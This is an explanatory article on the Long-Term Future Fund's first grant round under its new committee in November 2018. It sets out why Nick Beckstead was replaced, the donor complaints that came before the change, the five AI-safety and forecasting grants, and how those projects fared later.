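# The Long-Term Future Fund's November 2018 grants: the first report under new managers

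## Why the fund got new managers in 2018

The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations for projects meant to improve the long-term future, mostly by reducing risks from advanced AI. It was part of EA Funds, a platform for donors in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find out where money and work do the most good. Nick Beckstead managed the fund alone from its start in early 2017 until a committee of five replaced him in autumn 2018. The committee's first report, EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018), covers five grants totaling $95,500, about four fifths of it for AI safety. The fund lasted until 2026, when EA Funds announced in *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* that a Transformative AI Fund would replace it.

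Before the committee took over, Beckstead had made grants from the fund only twice. For much of 2018, donors complained that he made grants too rarely and explained too little.

### Giving through a manager

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity registered in the UK and the US, built the EA Funds platform in early 2017. CEA argued in *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017) that giving well takes more research than most donors have time for. A donor has to choose a cause, then an approach within that cause, then a charity that takes the approach and still needs money. CEA proposed that donors choose the cause and leave the rest to a specialist. Vaughan (2017), in *EA Funds beta launch*, compared the product to a mutual fund. The money legally belonged to CEA once donated. The manager recommended a grant, CEA's trustees approved it, and CEA paid. The platform opened on 28 February 2017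 as a three-month trial, and CEA decided to keep it going (*Update on Effective Altruism Funds*).

Three people managed the four funds. Beckstead ran two, one for the long-term future and one for building the effective altruism community. All three worked for GiveWell, a charity evaluator, or Open Philanthropy, the large foundation (since renamed Coefficient Giving) that dominated funding for work on AI risk. Beckstead was also a trustee of CEA, and CEA disclosed this.

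CEA deliberately chose foundation staff because they knew what Open Philanthropy was about to fund and could see which gaps it would leave. Vaughan also considered the worst case, in which a manager finds nothing better than the organisations Open Philanthropy already supports and gives the pooled money to one of them. Open Philanthropy can then cut its own grant by the same amount and spend the difference on whatever comes last on its list. A donor's dollar in effect adds to Open Philanthropy's budget, and Vaughan thought it plausible, though uncertain, that this last dollar did more good than a dollar given to one of GiveWell's recommended charities.

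That was the minimum, and Vaughan hoped for better, since a manager with a separate pot of money could also back projects that were too unusual, risky, small or urgent for the foundation. The same post acknowledged that the arrangement put more money in the hands of a few people with similar views, and set a target that no more than half the managers should come from Open Philanthropy after the trial. In August 2018, all the managers still came from Open Philanthropy or GiveWell.

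### Two rounds in sixteen months

The fund made its first grant on 21 March 2017, three weeks after launch. According to EA Funds' *March 2017* (2017), it gave $14,838 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a new non-profit that supplied administrative and technical help to researchers working on threats to humanity's survival. BERI's founder, Andrew Critch, had asked for $50,000. Beckstead gave him everything the fund then held, and the rest came from other sources. In a short writeup, Beckstead explained that he thought the idea made sense, knew Critch and believed he could carry it out, and expected to be able to judge the results in a year or two. He also said he had not looked much into whether someone else would have funded it.

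Four months later, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $403,890 for BERI, about 27 times as much. A manager with access to both budgets had an obvious reason to spend his time on the larger budget.

The fund made no more grants until July 2018, when Beckstead recommended giving four established organisations $917,002, all the money he had.

| Organisation | Its work | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend | $488,994 |
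| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | Workshops on reasoning, some of them run with MIRI to find researchers | $174,021 |
| CEA | A new project to expand academic research on global priorities | $162,537 |
| 80,000 Hours | Advice on careers that do good | $91,450 |

EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) explained both these grants and another $526,000 from the community fund in one paragraph of reasoning and a few bullet points. Beckstead suggested that the grantees use the money to save their employees' time or make them more productive, for instance by paying for better electronics or childcare. He reasoned that these organisations were much less short of money than they used to be, and that such spending would better reflect the value of staff time. The grantees could instead raise salaries or use the money for something else they thought better. He set the amounts roughly in proportion to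 the number of staff, but favoured MIRI because donors had shown more interest in the long-term fund.

Beckstead referred readers to Open Philanthropy's pages for his opinion of each organisation, so a donor who wanted to know why MIRI received more than half of the round had to read another funder's explanation of a different grant. MIRI (2018) announced the grant in the same update as a $1.02 million gift from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor, which fits Beckstead's view that money was no longer the main constraint.

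### What donors objected to

The complaints began well before that round. In January 2018 Henry Stanley, a donor, published *EA Funds hands out money very infrequently*, a short post listing the balances of all four funds, which together held about $1.1 million. The Long-Term Future Fund held $348,167, around 95% of everything it had ever received. CEA told him that managers had wide discretion over timing and tended to give large amounts infrequently. It also confirmed that the money was in cash, earning nothing.

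Stanley made a fuller case in April. In a survey, organisations in the movement had valued a donation a year away at 12% less than one today. At that rate, holding $348,167 for a year costs its eventual recipients the equivalent of about $42,000. Stanley also argued that without a schedule, donors could not decide sensibly between the fund and a direct gift, and that the longer the fund held the money, the further a manager's plans could drift from what the donor had in mind.

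Beckstead posted an update the same month. He wrote that he was a few months behind a schedule he had never made public, and that he would recommend grants using up the whole balance by 1 July at the latest. After that, he expected to make grants about once a year. He would rarely consider unsolicited proposals for small new projects because he lacked the time to vet them. He worried less about wasting money than about a badly vetted project representing an important idea poorly, lingering after it failed and keeping a better project from taking its place, or causing "other forms of harm". He advised small projects to apply to EA Grants, a separate CEA programme.

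On 23 July Evan Gaensbauer, a member of the movement who did not himself give to the funds, posted the most detailed criticism, *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability*. Gaensbauer (2018) pointed out that Beckstead was sending new projects to EA Grants, which was closed to applications and had given no reopening date. The Long-Term Future Fund by then appeared to have over $1 million unallocated, though that figure was somewhat too high. CEA later explained that its March balances had counted promised money, including large "donations" from people who were only testing the website. CEA staff had twice told the community to expect news, once within a couple of weeks and once by July, and none had come.

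Gaensbauer mainly objected to the fund's web page, which told donors that the manager had a record of backing newer organisations and that this trend was "likely to continue". Beckstead announced the opposite in his April update. Gaensbauer asked people to stop giving to both of Beckstead's funds until CEA produced a new plan or appointed more managers.

Beckstead answered within a day, and again on 2 August. He said he had made few grants because he could make most of the ones he wanted through Open Philanthropy, which had a larger budget. Since the launch he had also met fewer young organisations worth funding than he expected, and EA Grants had started. He agreed that "likely" was too strong in the sentence on the web page and that "may" would have been right. The sentence was listed under reasons *not* to donate, and he had meant it as a warning that new organisations are risky. He still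 thought the natural reading of the page was that donors were giving him money to regrant at his discretion.

He has a fair case based on the wording of that page. But the launch material weakens it, because Vaughan had listed unusual, risky and very small projects among the main reasons to give, so donors had reason to expect such grants.

The July grants, announced a week after Gaensbauer's post, drew more criticism. One anonymous commenter thought that someone could have written the rationale in three minutes. Beckstead had attributed the exclusion of university groups to university spending rules, but another commenter questioned this, noting that academic grants often buy researchers' time directly by paying for teaching cover. Someone who had donated monthly for more than a year had already decided to cancel. Others defended Beckstead, including a donor and former CEA employee who valued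 being able to leave the whole decision to someone with his judgement. Gaensbauer himself defended the idea of spending on staff, and said he did not believe Beckstead had acted in bad faith.

The two main complaints are slightly at odds. If the grantees were not short of money, the delay probably cost them less than 12% a year. But then, as several commenters said, it is hard to see why they were the best place for the money. One commenter had warned at the launch that the funds might put money "on the wrong side of a bottleneck", since Open Philanthropy was already spending less than it had budgeted. Another now concluded that giving to Beckstead's funds was about as good as giving to Open Philanthropy directly. By July 2018, donors had got roughly the outcome that Vaughan had described in 2017 as the worst case.

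### CEA's August update

In August CEA announced that Beckstead would step down from both funds. It also admitted that it had moved staff from EA Funds to other projects early in 2018, and it regretted not saying so openly. It had waited until it had good news to announce, and meanwhile people had begun to doubt how it was running the platform. CEA also withdrew part of the original pitch. It had assumed that managers from GiveWell and Open Philanthropy would easily find grants that their employers were reluctant to make but that were as good as their usual ones. This had not always turned out to be true, and CEA now wrote that a well-connected donor might plausibly do better alone.

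Beckstead's statement in the same post is the fullest account of why he left. He had taken the job on the understanding that he would fund what Open Philanthropy could not, without spending much extra time. Open Philanthropy's budget in these areas then grew faster than he expected, and he came across fewer grants that it could not make. He could have looked for more, but thought his time did more good at Open Philanthropy. He wrote that the funds would do better with managers "who can't make most of their grants through other means".

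Most likely, Beckstead wanted to leave because the job no longer made sense to him, and public pressure made CEA act faster and influenced what followed. He told CEA that he was interested in leaving when he drafted his April update, and CEA began looking for successors in late May, two months before Gaensbauer's post. In his reply of 23 July, Beckstead described a new manager only as a possibility under consideration, so Gaensbauer did not know that the change he was arguing for was already under way. Earlier criticism may still have played a part, since the April update mentions concern about infrequent grants. Kerry Vaughan, who worked at CEA at the time, wrote in 2021 that Gaensbauer's post had exposed a problem that "would have taken much longer to address otherwise".

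### The committee

That autumn CEA named new teams for three of its four funds. Matt Fallshaw, co-founder of the accessories company Bellroy, became chair of the Long-Term Future Fund. He had helped build the movement's early websites and divided his time between MIRI in Berkeley and his home in Melbourne. He stayed less than a year; CEA's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019) names Matt Wage as his successor.

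Wage was one of the four other members. He had studied philosophy at Princeton, and Boyer recounts in *Bioethicist Peter Singer Explains Why You Should Make Donations That Save Lives* that Wage gave up plans for Oxford to join a trading firm so that he could give more away. Helen Toner had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. According to her biography from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, she spent nine months in Beijing between that job and her next one, studying Chinese AI as an affiliate of an Oxford research centre. Oliver Habryka ran LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI; *Filan Cabinet Podcast with Oliver Habryka Transcript* introduces him as head of the organisation behind it. Alex Zhu had co-founded AlphaSheets, a spreadsheet software company, in 2015, according to Zonebourse's *Alex Zhu*. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser, and Jonas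 Vollmer of the EA Foundation, another charity in the movement, joined him.

The members came close to what Beckstead had asked for. Habryka wrote in a question session that December, *What generally is your criteria for evaluating opportunities?*, that he controlled no other grant money except LessWrong's budget and expected to spend three or four hours a week on the fund. Fallshaw and Wage gave from their own earnings. The team was less detached from the existing grantees, since its chair worked part-time with MIRI, the largest recipient of Beckstead's final round. One questioner asked why the team had no experts in the traditional sense, such as people with doctorates in AI or biosecurity.

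CEA expected that committees, with more people, would put more total effort into finding and checking each grant and would bring a wider range of views and contacts. It also expected some members to learn grantmaking on the job. Finally, it expected committees to have more capacity to publish detailed writeups. After July, donors had more reason to hold them to that promise than to any of the others.

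The fund would now make grants three times a year, in November, February and June. As late as August, CEA had argued against a fixed schedule, saying that managers should give when they saw a good opportunity because a good grant made late is likely to be better than a rushed one.

CEA thought the largest risk was that a team might fail to agree or fall into bad group habits. Each team therefore worked out its own way of making decisions. The Long-Term Future Fund was considering approval voting, in which each member marks every option they find acceptable and the options with the most marks win. CEA called the arrangement a pilot and planned to review it after the June 2019 round. The global development fund kept its single manager, Elie Hassenfeld, as "something of a control group".

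A commenter welcomed the changes but wished CEA would acknowledge how long ago the community had foreseen the problems. CEA replied that feedback from donors had inspired the reform "to a large degree". The new teams had until November to choose their first grants and publish their reasons, in time for donors to read them before the end-of-year giving season.

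## What the November 2018 report funded and why

The new managers hurried their first round so that donors could see, before the giving season, what kinds of projects they were likely to fund. One of them posted a call for applications only days before the Saturday 24 November deadline.

The call was for individuals and small teams who were trying to start something, or who needed less than existing funders usually give, which it put at about $40,000. Its four examples were spending a few months on an open problem in AI alignment and writing blog posts about it, building a web app to relieve an administrative bottleneck at an organisation working on extinction risks, spending a few months learning a useful subject such as microeconomics, and spending a year testing an idea that could grow into an organisation.

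More than 50 small projects applied. EA Funds dates the payment 30 November on its website, but the copy of its report that a manager posted on the Effective Altruism Forum has 29 November. Either way, the managers had less than a week to choose. If all five had worked the three or four hours a week that Habryka expected to spend, they would have had at most 20 hours in total, or less than 25 minutes per application. They presumably worked longer that week, but they can't have had time to study 50 proposals closely.

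The managers acknowledged that they had no time to evaluate many promising-looking applications well enough to fund them, and said they might invite some of those applicants to apply again. As a result, they did not grant "all of the available funds in this round (approximately USD 120,000)". The $120,000 could be either the amount available or the amount held back. If it was the amount available, they held back only $24,500, enough for one or two more small grants. If it was the amount held back, they had started with about $215,000, and applicants missed out on much more money because the managers lacked time.

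| Recipient | Purpose | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Kulveit | Second year of a summer school on AI safety | $21,000 |
| Ozzie Gooen | An online forecasting community | $20,000 |
| Orpheus Lummis and Vaughn DiMarco | AI Safety Unconference at the NeurIPS conference | about $4,500 |
| MIRI | AI alignment research | $40,000 |
| Ought | Practical application of AI alignment ideas | $10,000 |

The web page's heading lists four grantees, but the page describes five grants and the payment ledger also lists five. The $95,500 total includes all five, so "four" is probably a mistake.

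All the grants except the forecasting one were for AI safety. They came to $75,500, or 79% of the total. The three new or smaller projects got $45,500 (48%), and the rest went to two established organisations, even though the round's call had been aimed at people starting out. None of the five grants paid an individual to study or do research for a few months, although two of the four examples in the call were of that kind.

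### The three smaller projects

Kulveit's summer school, listed on his forum profile as the Human-aligned AI Summer School, introduced potential researchers to technical problems in AI safety. The managers gave him all he asked for, and according to the ledger, the money went to the Czech Association for Effective Altruism. They believed that "well-run" education of this kind is valuable, by which they meant the quality of the teaching, the participants and the logistics. The first year appeared to have gone well, judging by public materials and what some managers knew privately about participants and their experiences. The managers did not say how many people had attended, or whether any had gone on to do research.

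Gooen wanted to bring together forecasters, researchers and data scientists to predict things that matter to the movement. His sample questions included how many Google searches people would make in 2020 for "reinforcement learning", a way of training AI systems by reward, and how many people would change their career plans that year because of 80,000 Hours. Organisations could then use the forecasts to set priorities. The managers said they funded the project because Gooen had designed and built Guesstimate, a spreadsheet for calculating with uncertain numbers, because a successful project of this type could be very valuable, and because some of them had discussed the plan with him in detail. The $20,000 was for basic setup and initial testing.

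Only the first and third of those reasons are relevant to whether the project would work. The managers did not estimate its chance of success or explain why organisations would act on its forecasts. Getting organisations to use the forecasts seems harder than producing them, since a forecast of Google searches is useful only to someone whose decision depends on it.

An unconference is a meeting whose participants set the programme. Lummis and DiMarco planned one on AI alignment for the last day of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, so that AI researchers with and without a background in safety could meet. The fund granted the 6,000 Canadian dollars they asked for, on condition that the event took place. NeurIPS was about a week away, and they had not yet decided whether to go ahead. The managers wrote that they had judged the application on similar grounds to the summer school's.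 They had dealt directly with some of the organisers and thought well of some of the alignment organisations taking part.

### MIRI and Ought

MIRI was best known for mathematical work on how an idealised reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. In an update that November, it described new lines of research and said it would keep most new results private by default. The managers called this research "one promising approach" to alignment. Drawing on MIRI's own fundraising post, they added that MIRI expected to find productive uses for more money and had given examples of how extra funding had helped that year.

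This is little justification for the largest grant of the round. The managers did not say what made the approach promising or why $40,000 was the right amount. They also did not explain how they dealt with the secrecy, which makes it hard for any funder to judge the work. Funding research that no outsider can read may mean paying people who produce nothing, but refusing to fund it gives researchers a reason to publish findings they think are dangerous.

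Ought, a younger non-profit, was studying whether many people who each see only a small part of a problem could together answer a question too hard for any one of them. It hoped that AI systems could later do the same in steps that people can check. The managers thought that the approach was interesting and worth trying, and that the team was strong. They kept the grant small because they understood that hiring limited Ought more than funding did. They made the grant partly to show the type of organisation they were likely to fund in future.

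The managers openly used $10,000 as a signal, which is reasonable in a round meant to inform donors. But they did not apply the same test to Ought and MIRI. They gave Ought less because money was not its main constraint. Four months earlier, Beckstead had said much the same about MIRI, which had since received his grant and a larger anonymous gift. MIRI's plans to expand may justify the difference, but the managers did not explain it.

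The fund's managers did not stick to the hiring argument for long, either. In *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), they described their reasoning on Ought as largely unchanged and reprinted the November paragraph, including the sentence explaining why the grant was small, but this time the grant was $50,000. The only new reason they gave was that Ought got almost all its funding from two sources and wanted more.

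The November report names Fallshaw, the chair who worked part-time with MIRI, as one of its five authors, but it doesn't mention the connection. Nothing published with MIRI's grant says whether he took part in the decision, and he may have stepped aside.

The managers later explained how they handled conflicts of interest, in an exchange about the August 2019 grants, *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*. Whoever noticed a possible conflict described it in a comment in the spreadsheet of applications, and the other managers decided what to do. They were also discussing a more formal policy, though they expected always to need a fairly loose definition of a conflict. A reader replied that this information helped in deciding how much to trust the fund and should have been in the main post. It is unclear whether the committee already worked this way in November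 2018.

### Reasons that donors could not check

For all three smaller projects, the managers cited personal contact or private knowledge. This was reasonable, because new projects have little public record and donors who give through a manager are partly relying on what the manager knows about people. In a round this short, personal knowledge may also have determined who got funded, because the managers could decide fastest on people they or their friends had already met. They would have been more likely to run out of time to evaluate an equally good applicant whom none of them knew.

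A donor could not check any of this. The managers could have said more without breaking confidentiality, such as how many participants they had heard from and whether any had been disappointed. They also listed no doubts about the five grants, apart from the remark about hiring at Ought and the condition on the unconference. Beckstead was franker in his short 2017 note on BERI, where he admitted that he had done little to check whether others would fund it.

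Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, reviewed the grants of November 2018 and April 2019 using public information. He had received a grant from the fund in 2020. He found the writeups more informative than Beckstead's but the reasoning "sometimes opaque", and he noted that grantmakers sometimes knew more than they chose to publish. His remark covers both rounds, but it fits November well, when the managers explained each grant in a paragraph or two.

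### How much more the fund could have given

The managers ended by estimating their room for more funding, meaning how much they could give out at their current standard. They would have been interested in granting about $250,000 to the small projects that applied. This was more than they had expected from such a short call for applications, and more than five times what they gave to small projects.

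The $250,000 figure is less certain than it looks. The managers had just said they lacked time to evaluate many promising applications properly, so it must include projects that made a good first impression but might have failed a closer look. But it also excludes anyone who missed the call or couldn't write a proposal in a few days.

The managers thought they could get a similar level of applications every three months, giving about $800,000 a year for small projects. They did not explain why this was less than four times $250,000, which is $1 million. They may have expected later rounds to be weaker, or had in mind the three rounds a year that CEA had scheduled, which would come to $750,000. They then supposed that the best use of the money would be 40% for small projects and 60% for established organisations, which makes the yearly total $2 million.

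The $1.2 million for established organisations follows from applying the managers' assumed 40:60 split to $800,000 for small projects, not from looking at what those organisations needed. At November's actual split, with 48% for small projects, the same $800,000 would imply a total of about $1.7 million rather than $2 million. With the 40:60 split and $1 million for small projects, the total would be $2.5 million.

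According to the ledger, the fund paid out about $1.76 million in 2019, close to the estimated $2 million. But MIRI, Ought and CFAR together received only $250,000 of it, or 14%, and most of the rest went to individuals and small groups. The managers had therefore underestimated how much they would want to give to small projects and greatly overestimated the share for established organisations. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived during the next round, and the managers reopened applications for two weeks because of it.

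### Were small projects short of money?

The estimate started a short forum discussion about the belief, then common in the movement, that work on the long-term future lacked talented people rather than money. One commenter put the funding gap for small and new projects at more than $1 million, counting only projects they were confident would do more good than harm. The commenter thought two slogans had done damage: that the field is "talent constrained" and that Open Philanthropy's money had changed everything.

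The report argued that plenty of money for large, established organisations doesn't mean that small, unproven projects have enough. Established organisations can grow only so fast without harming themselves, and they struggle to hire, sometimes because they need very specific skills. More money does little to solve either problem. Small new projects probably lack money, and they also lack advisers and connections to people who can vouch for them.

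The commenter took the two dimensions from an unpublished analysis by Karl Koch and the strategy team at the first AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers do research in teams. David Kristoffersson, a member of that team, credited it to his colleague Justin Shovelain. Kristoffersson suggested that funders might want better ways to assess the risks of supporting new projects. Another commenter pointed out that a failed application is a relatively bigger loss for a small group, because its most capable people have to stop their work to write it.

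One of the fund's managers basically agreed with the first commenter, but gave a different reason for stopping at about $1 million a year for small projects. The limit came from the fund's structure and its simple way of collecting applications. Beyond that amount, the manager would prefer that other groups start making grants or that the fund change how it worked. The manager called $1 million "my part of the estimate", so the managers probably made separate guesses, and the published $800,000 may be a compromise between them.

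The exchange helps to explain the grants. If the commenter was right, it was normal for Ought to struggle to hire and for small projects to need money, and a fund with $100,000 or $200,000 would do the most good by funding the small projects. The managers partly followed that logic, but the evidence for it was weak. More than 50 applications in a few days show that many people wanted money, but not how many of their projects deserved it, and the commenter's $1 million was a personal estimate with no list of projects to support it.

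### Would someone else have paid?

In December 2018 Larks, who writes a yearly review of AI safety research and charities, doubted that new managers would solve the fund's underlying problem. Larks argued that Beckstead had presumably come across plenty of possible grants through his work, and would have made them if the fund had really had a lower bar than Open Philanthropy. Larks conceded that more managers might find more uncontroversial ideas to fund. Someone replied that this was one of the main reasons for the change, and that the new managers probably had no other large budget that was easier to use.

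Larks's argument depends on a well-connected manager hearing about most of the good small projects anyway. The November round gives some reason to doubt that, because a few days of open applications brought in more than 50 proposals, and Beckstead had rarely considered unsolicited ones. But the managers already knew something, directly or through others, about the people running the three small projects that won grants, so the round does not show that an open call finds good projects outside the managers' circle.

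Gaensbauer, who had urged people in July 2018 to stop giving to Beckstead's funds, changed his mind after the April 2019 grants. He counted a recommendation as unique to the fund if neither individual donors nor a large foundation would have found or funded the project without it. Of the 23 recommendations, 20 met that test, and they made up $673,150 of the $923,150 total, or 73%. He then excluded four grants worth $138,000 that several commenters had thought too risky, leaving 16 grants and 58% of the money. He called the change since the previous year "extremely significant".

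Gaensbauer's measure is based on the type of recipient. He left out the three recommendations to MIRI, CFAR and Ought, and presumed that nobody else would have funded any of the others. By the same measure, three of the five November grants and 48% of the money qualify, so April looks much better than November. The comparison usefully shows how far the fund had moved towards small projects. It is weaker evidence that the projects would otherwise have gone unfunded, because Gaensbauer did not report asking other funders what they would have done.

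At least two of Gaensbauer's 20 cases also received money from elsewhere. The psychologist Lucius Caviola received $50,000 from the fund for research at Harvard, and the ledger lists $80,000 for the same post from another EA Funds pool a month earlier. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, received $39,000 from the fund, and by 2021, according to Sempere, his viewers were also giving him about $12,000 a year. Other donors could therefore find two projects that Gaensbauer had counted as out of their reach, though this doesn't prove that the fund's grants were unnecessary. The November managers did not say whether anyone else had been willing to pay for any of their three small projects.

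## What became of the five projects

The summer school still exists, and a research tool that Ought developed is now a separate company. MIRI has given up the research that the November grant supported, at least as its main effort, and Gooen has moved on from his forecasting platform. The unconference went ahead in December 2018, and others followed. Most of the grants were too small to explain much of what happened later, but the money could plausibly have made a difference to the three smaller projects at the time.

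### The summer school and the unconference

The first school took place in Prague in 2018. In the write-up *Human-aligned AI summer school*, a participant recalled about 15 hours of talks.

The fund paid for the second Human-aligned AI Summer School, in 2019, which almost certainly took place. The organisers of another workshop near Prague, *Epistea Summer Experiment*, scheduled theirs for late July that year so that people could attend both. That shows only that the school was planned, but the numbering of later schools suggests that it went ahead. *Announcing Human-aligned AI Summer School* calls the July 2024 school the fourth, so there must have been two between 2018 and 2024. *prg.ai newsletter #25* (2022) lists one for August 2022, which leaves 2019 as the most likely year for the other.

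*Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025* announced a fifth school for July 2025, with Kulveit among the speakers. *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2026* (2026) invited applications for the sixth, a four-day school in July 2026 for doctoral students, AI researchers and talented students who already understand current machine learning. The organisers expected to fill most places by mid-June. The programme included a session on how the classical arguments for AI risk have fared against a decade of evidence.

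The $21,000 came when the school had run only once. It may well have determined whether the second edition happened, or how many people could afford to come. It explains less about the later editions, because the organisers had to raise money for each of those too. The school's survival is also weak evidence of whether it produces alignment researchers, which was the point of the grant, and the organisers gave no figures on that in their 2026 announcement.

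The organisers of the unconference were still undecided when the managers approved their grant, so even $4,500 could easily have tipped the decision. In the fund's April 2019 report, Habryka wrote that the managers had received positive testimonials and that he was happy with the grant overall. He did not say how many people attended or who wrote the testimonials, and testimonials tend to come from people who enjoyed an event. Lummis later organised more unconferences on AI safety, some alongside NeurIPS and some online.

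### Gooen's forecasting platform

By early 2019 Gooen was testing Foretold, a website where forecasters could assign probabilities to a range of possible values instead of entering a single number. In his second application to the fund, he asked for $70,000 to hire a software engineer and wrote that the first grant had given him "the security to be more ambitious". People at several organisations had told him they would use Foretold once it had certain features. He still had to work out how users could find their way through 1,000 or more open questions.

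Habryka recommended the full amount, but worried most that people might not use the product. He still admired how well Gooen had built Guesstimate, which had counted in Gooen's favour in November, but now added that it had "faltered due to low user numbers" and little interest from industry. The team at the software company owned by Fallshaw, the committee's chair, had also struggled to attract users to a site it built called PredictionBook. Habryka thought the grant was still worth making. He expected many such projects to fail before one succeeded, and Gooen was publishing his thinking, so others could build on it even if Foretold found no audience.

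Foretold did not become the forecasting community that Gooen had described in 2018. In a March 2022 note, Linchuan Zhang, one of the fund's later managers, wrote that Manifold Markets, a new site where users bet play money on future events, appeared to be far outpacing several forecasting projects, including Foretold. Zhang was comparing how fast the teams developed their software, not how useful their forecasts were. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fund gave Manifold's three founders $200,000 for four months' work, more than twice what Gooen had received in his two grants.

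Gooen later founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a non-profit. It stopped developing Foretold and built Squiggle, a programming language for making estimates with uncertain numbers. Squiggle has more in common with Guesstimate than with the online community the fund paid for.

The main evidence that the grant changed Gooen's plans is his own statement, which he made while asking the same fund for more money. The claim is plausible, since $20,000 covers several months' living costs for someone working mostly alone.

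### MIRI and Ought

MIRI's $40,000 was less than a tenth of what Beckstead had given it four months earlier, and it probably didn't change MIRI's research. Habryka came close to saying this in April 2019, when he praised MIRI's staff and judgement at length but recommended only $50,000 because its finances were solid and he thought extra money would do less good there.

Habryka was unsure about this reasoning. If a few organisations produce most of the value in a field, and what makes them good (their staff, approach and choice of problem) changes slowly, a funder should keep giving to the best ones even after covering their obvious needs. But he doubted that he could reliably tell which organisations were best. He also worried that an organisation with more money than it can use might hire too many people or lose focus.

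As evidence that MIRI was making progress, he cited an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. MIRI published that work in 2016, so it was weak evidence about the newer research the fund was supporting. In a strategy update at the end of 2020, MIRI reported that this newer research, begun in 2017, had largely failed. Its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. By then the committee had given MIRI $190,000, including $100,000 in March 2020.

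A funder of uncertain research has to expect some of it to fail, so the outcome alone doesn't make the grants a mistake. But the managers gave so few reasons in 2018 that nobody can now check whether they judged the research well. In 2024 MIRI shifted its priorities to policy and public communication, and in 2025 two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing for a worldwide halt to the development of superhuman AI.

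Ought continued its experiments on dividing hard questions among many people, and later built Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find and summarise academic papers. Elicit builds on Ought's original idea by dividing a research task into smaller steps whose results a user can check. It became a separate company in 2023.

The fund's first $10,000 can't have contributed much to any of this, and the $50,000 that followed in April 2019 could only have helped a little.

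### Repeat grants in April 2019

Four of the five November projects led to another grant in the next round.

| Recipient | November 2018 | April 2019 | Purpose of the second grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gooen | $20,000 | $70,000 | Forecasting software |
| Lummis | about $4,500 (with DiMarco) | $10,000 | Study before a doctorate |
| MIRI | $40,000 | $50,000 | Unrestricted |
| Ought | $10,000 | $50,000 | Unrestricted |

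Together they received $180,000, about a fifth of what the fund paid out in that round. These grants show that the managers still had confidence in the recipients, but they are weak evidence of what the projects had achieved. The fund dated the April payments 21 March 2019, less than four months after the November ones. By then the unconference was over, but the summer school was still months away and Gooen had only started testing his platform.

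Lummis's second grant was quite different from the first. It was for studying textbooks, rebuilding well-known learning algorithms from scratch, taking part in an AI safety reading group at Mila (a research institute in Montreal), and maintaining a public index of AI safety papers. Habryka probably felt less confident about this grant than about any other he recommended in that round. He did not know Lummis well and had not had time to look into the reviews he received. He accepted this because the grant was the smallest of the round and seemed unlikely to do much harm. In November, according to EA Funds, the managers had dealt directly with "some of the organizers" of the unconference. They may have meant DiMarco, or one of the other managers may have known Lummis better than Habryka did.

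The April report also includes a grant to Robert Miles, whose November application had been unsuccessful. He had asked for money to make videos with RAISE, a project that was developing an online course on AI safety. Habryka was sceptical of the course and thought Miles should concentrate on his own videos, which the April grant left him free to do. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views each at the time. The nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000, according to Sempere, who rated the grant as more successful than expected.

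### Sempere's ratings

Sempere's 2021 review is the only attempt to rate the grants from both rounds on a common scale. He searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, hoping to get 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. He mostly worked alone and contacted few people. Gooen, who had received money in both rounds, suggested the study.

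Sempere rated 23 grants. Six had done better than expected, five as well as expected and three less well than hoped. Three had failed, and six had left too little information to judge. He left out another five, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest.

Sempere put the success rate at "30 to 40%", lower than most ways of counting would give. In the table below, a grant counts as successful if it did at least as well as expected.

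| Grants counted | Successful | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All rated grants | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| All rated grants, by money | $325,750 of $803,650 | 41% |
| Only those with enough information | 11 of 17 | 65% |
| All grants, including the five left out | 11 of 28 | 39% |

The last row, which comes to 33% measured by money, is the only one that fits his range. But it counts unrated grants as unsuccessful, and he did not say he had counted this way. He may have given only a rough impression.

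The largest uncertainty comes from the six grants with too little information to judge, which took 36% of the money. If all six succeeded, the success rate rises to 74%. Sempere at first tended to assume that projects with no trace online had failed. When he followed up on some of them, he discovered work that was unpublished or hard to find, so leaving these grants out is fairer than counting them as failures.

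Sempere's categories also don't measure how large a success was. He told a reader that he had judged each grant by whether it achieved its stated purpose or something similarly valuable, so a workshop that went to plan counts as much as a major research result. Funders who practise hits-based giving, which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes, care mostly about the size of the best results.

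Sempere found the success rate a little disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. One commenter's first reaction was that so many successes meant the fund was taking too little risk. Another set aside the six unknown cases and noticed that six grants had done better than expected and six worse, which would suggest that the expectations were realistic. That would reflect well on the managers only if the expectations were theirs, but Sempere had to infer them from the short published descriptions.

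He also observed that grantees did significantly better if they had already done the kind of work they proposed. If that holds generally, it favours applicants like Kulveit, who had already run the school once. But if funders favour such applicants, people may have to work unpaid before anyone will fund them.

The review gives no success rate for the November round alone because Sempere published only combined totals for its 28 grants, five from November and 23 from April, which the managers recommended in *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019). November accounts for less than a tenth of the money, so the combined figures mostly describe April. Sempere kept his notes on individual grants private, except for two examples from April, because he feared that a mistaken or negative review would hurt people who had taken reasonable risks.

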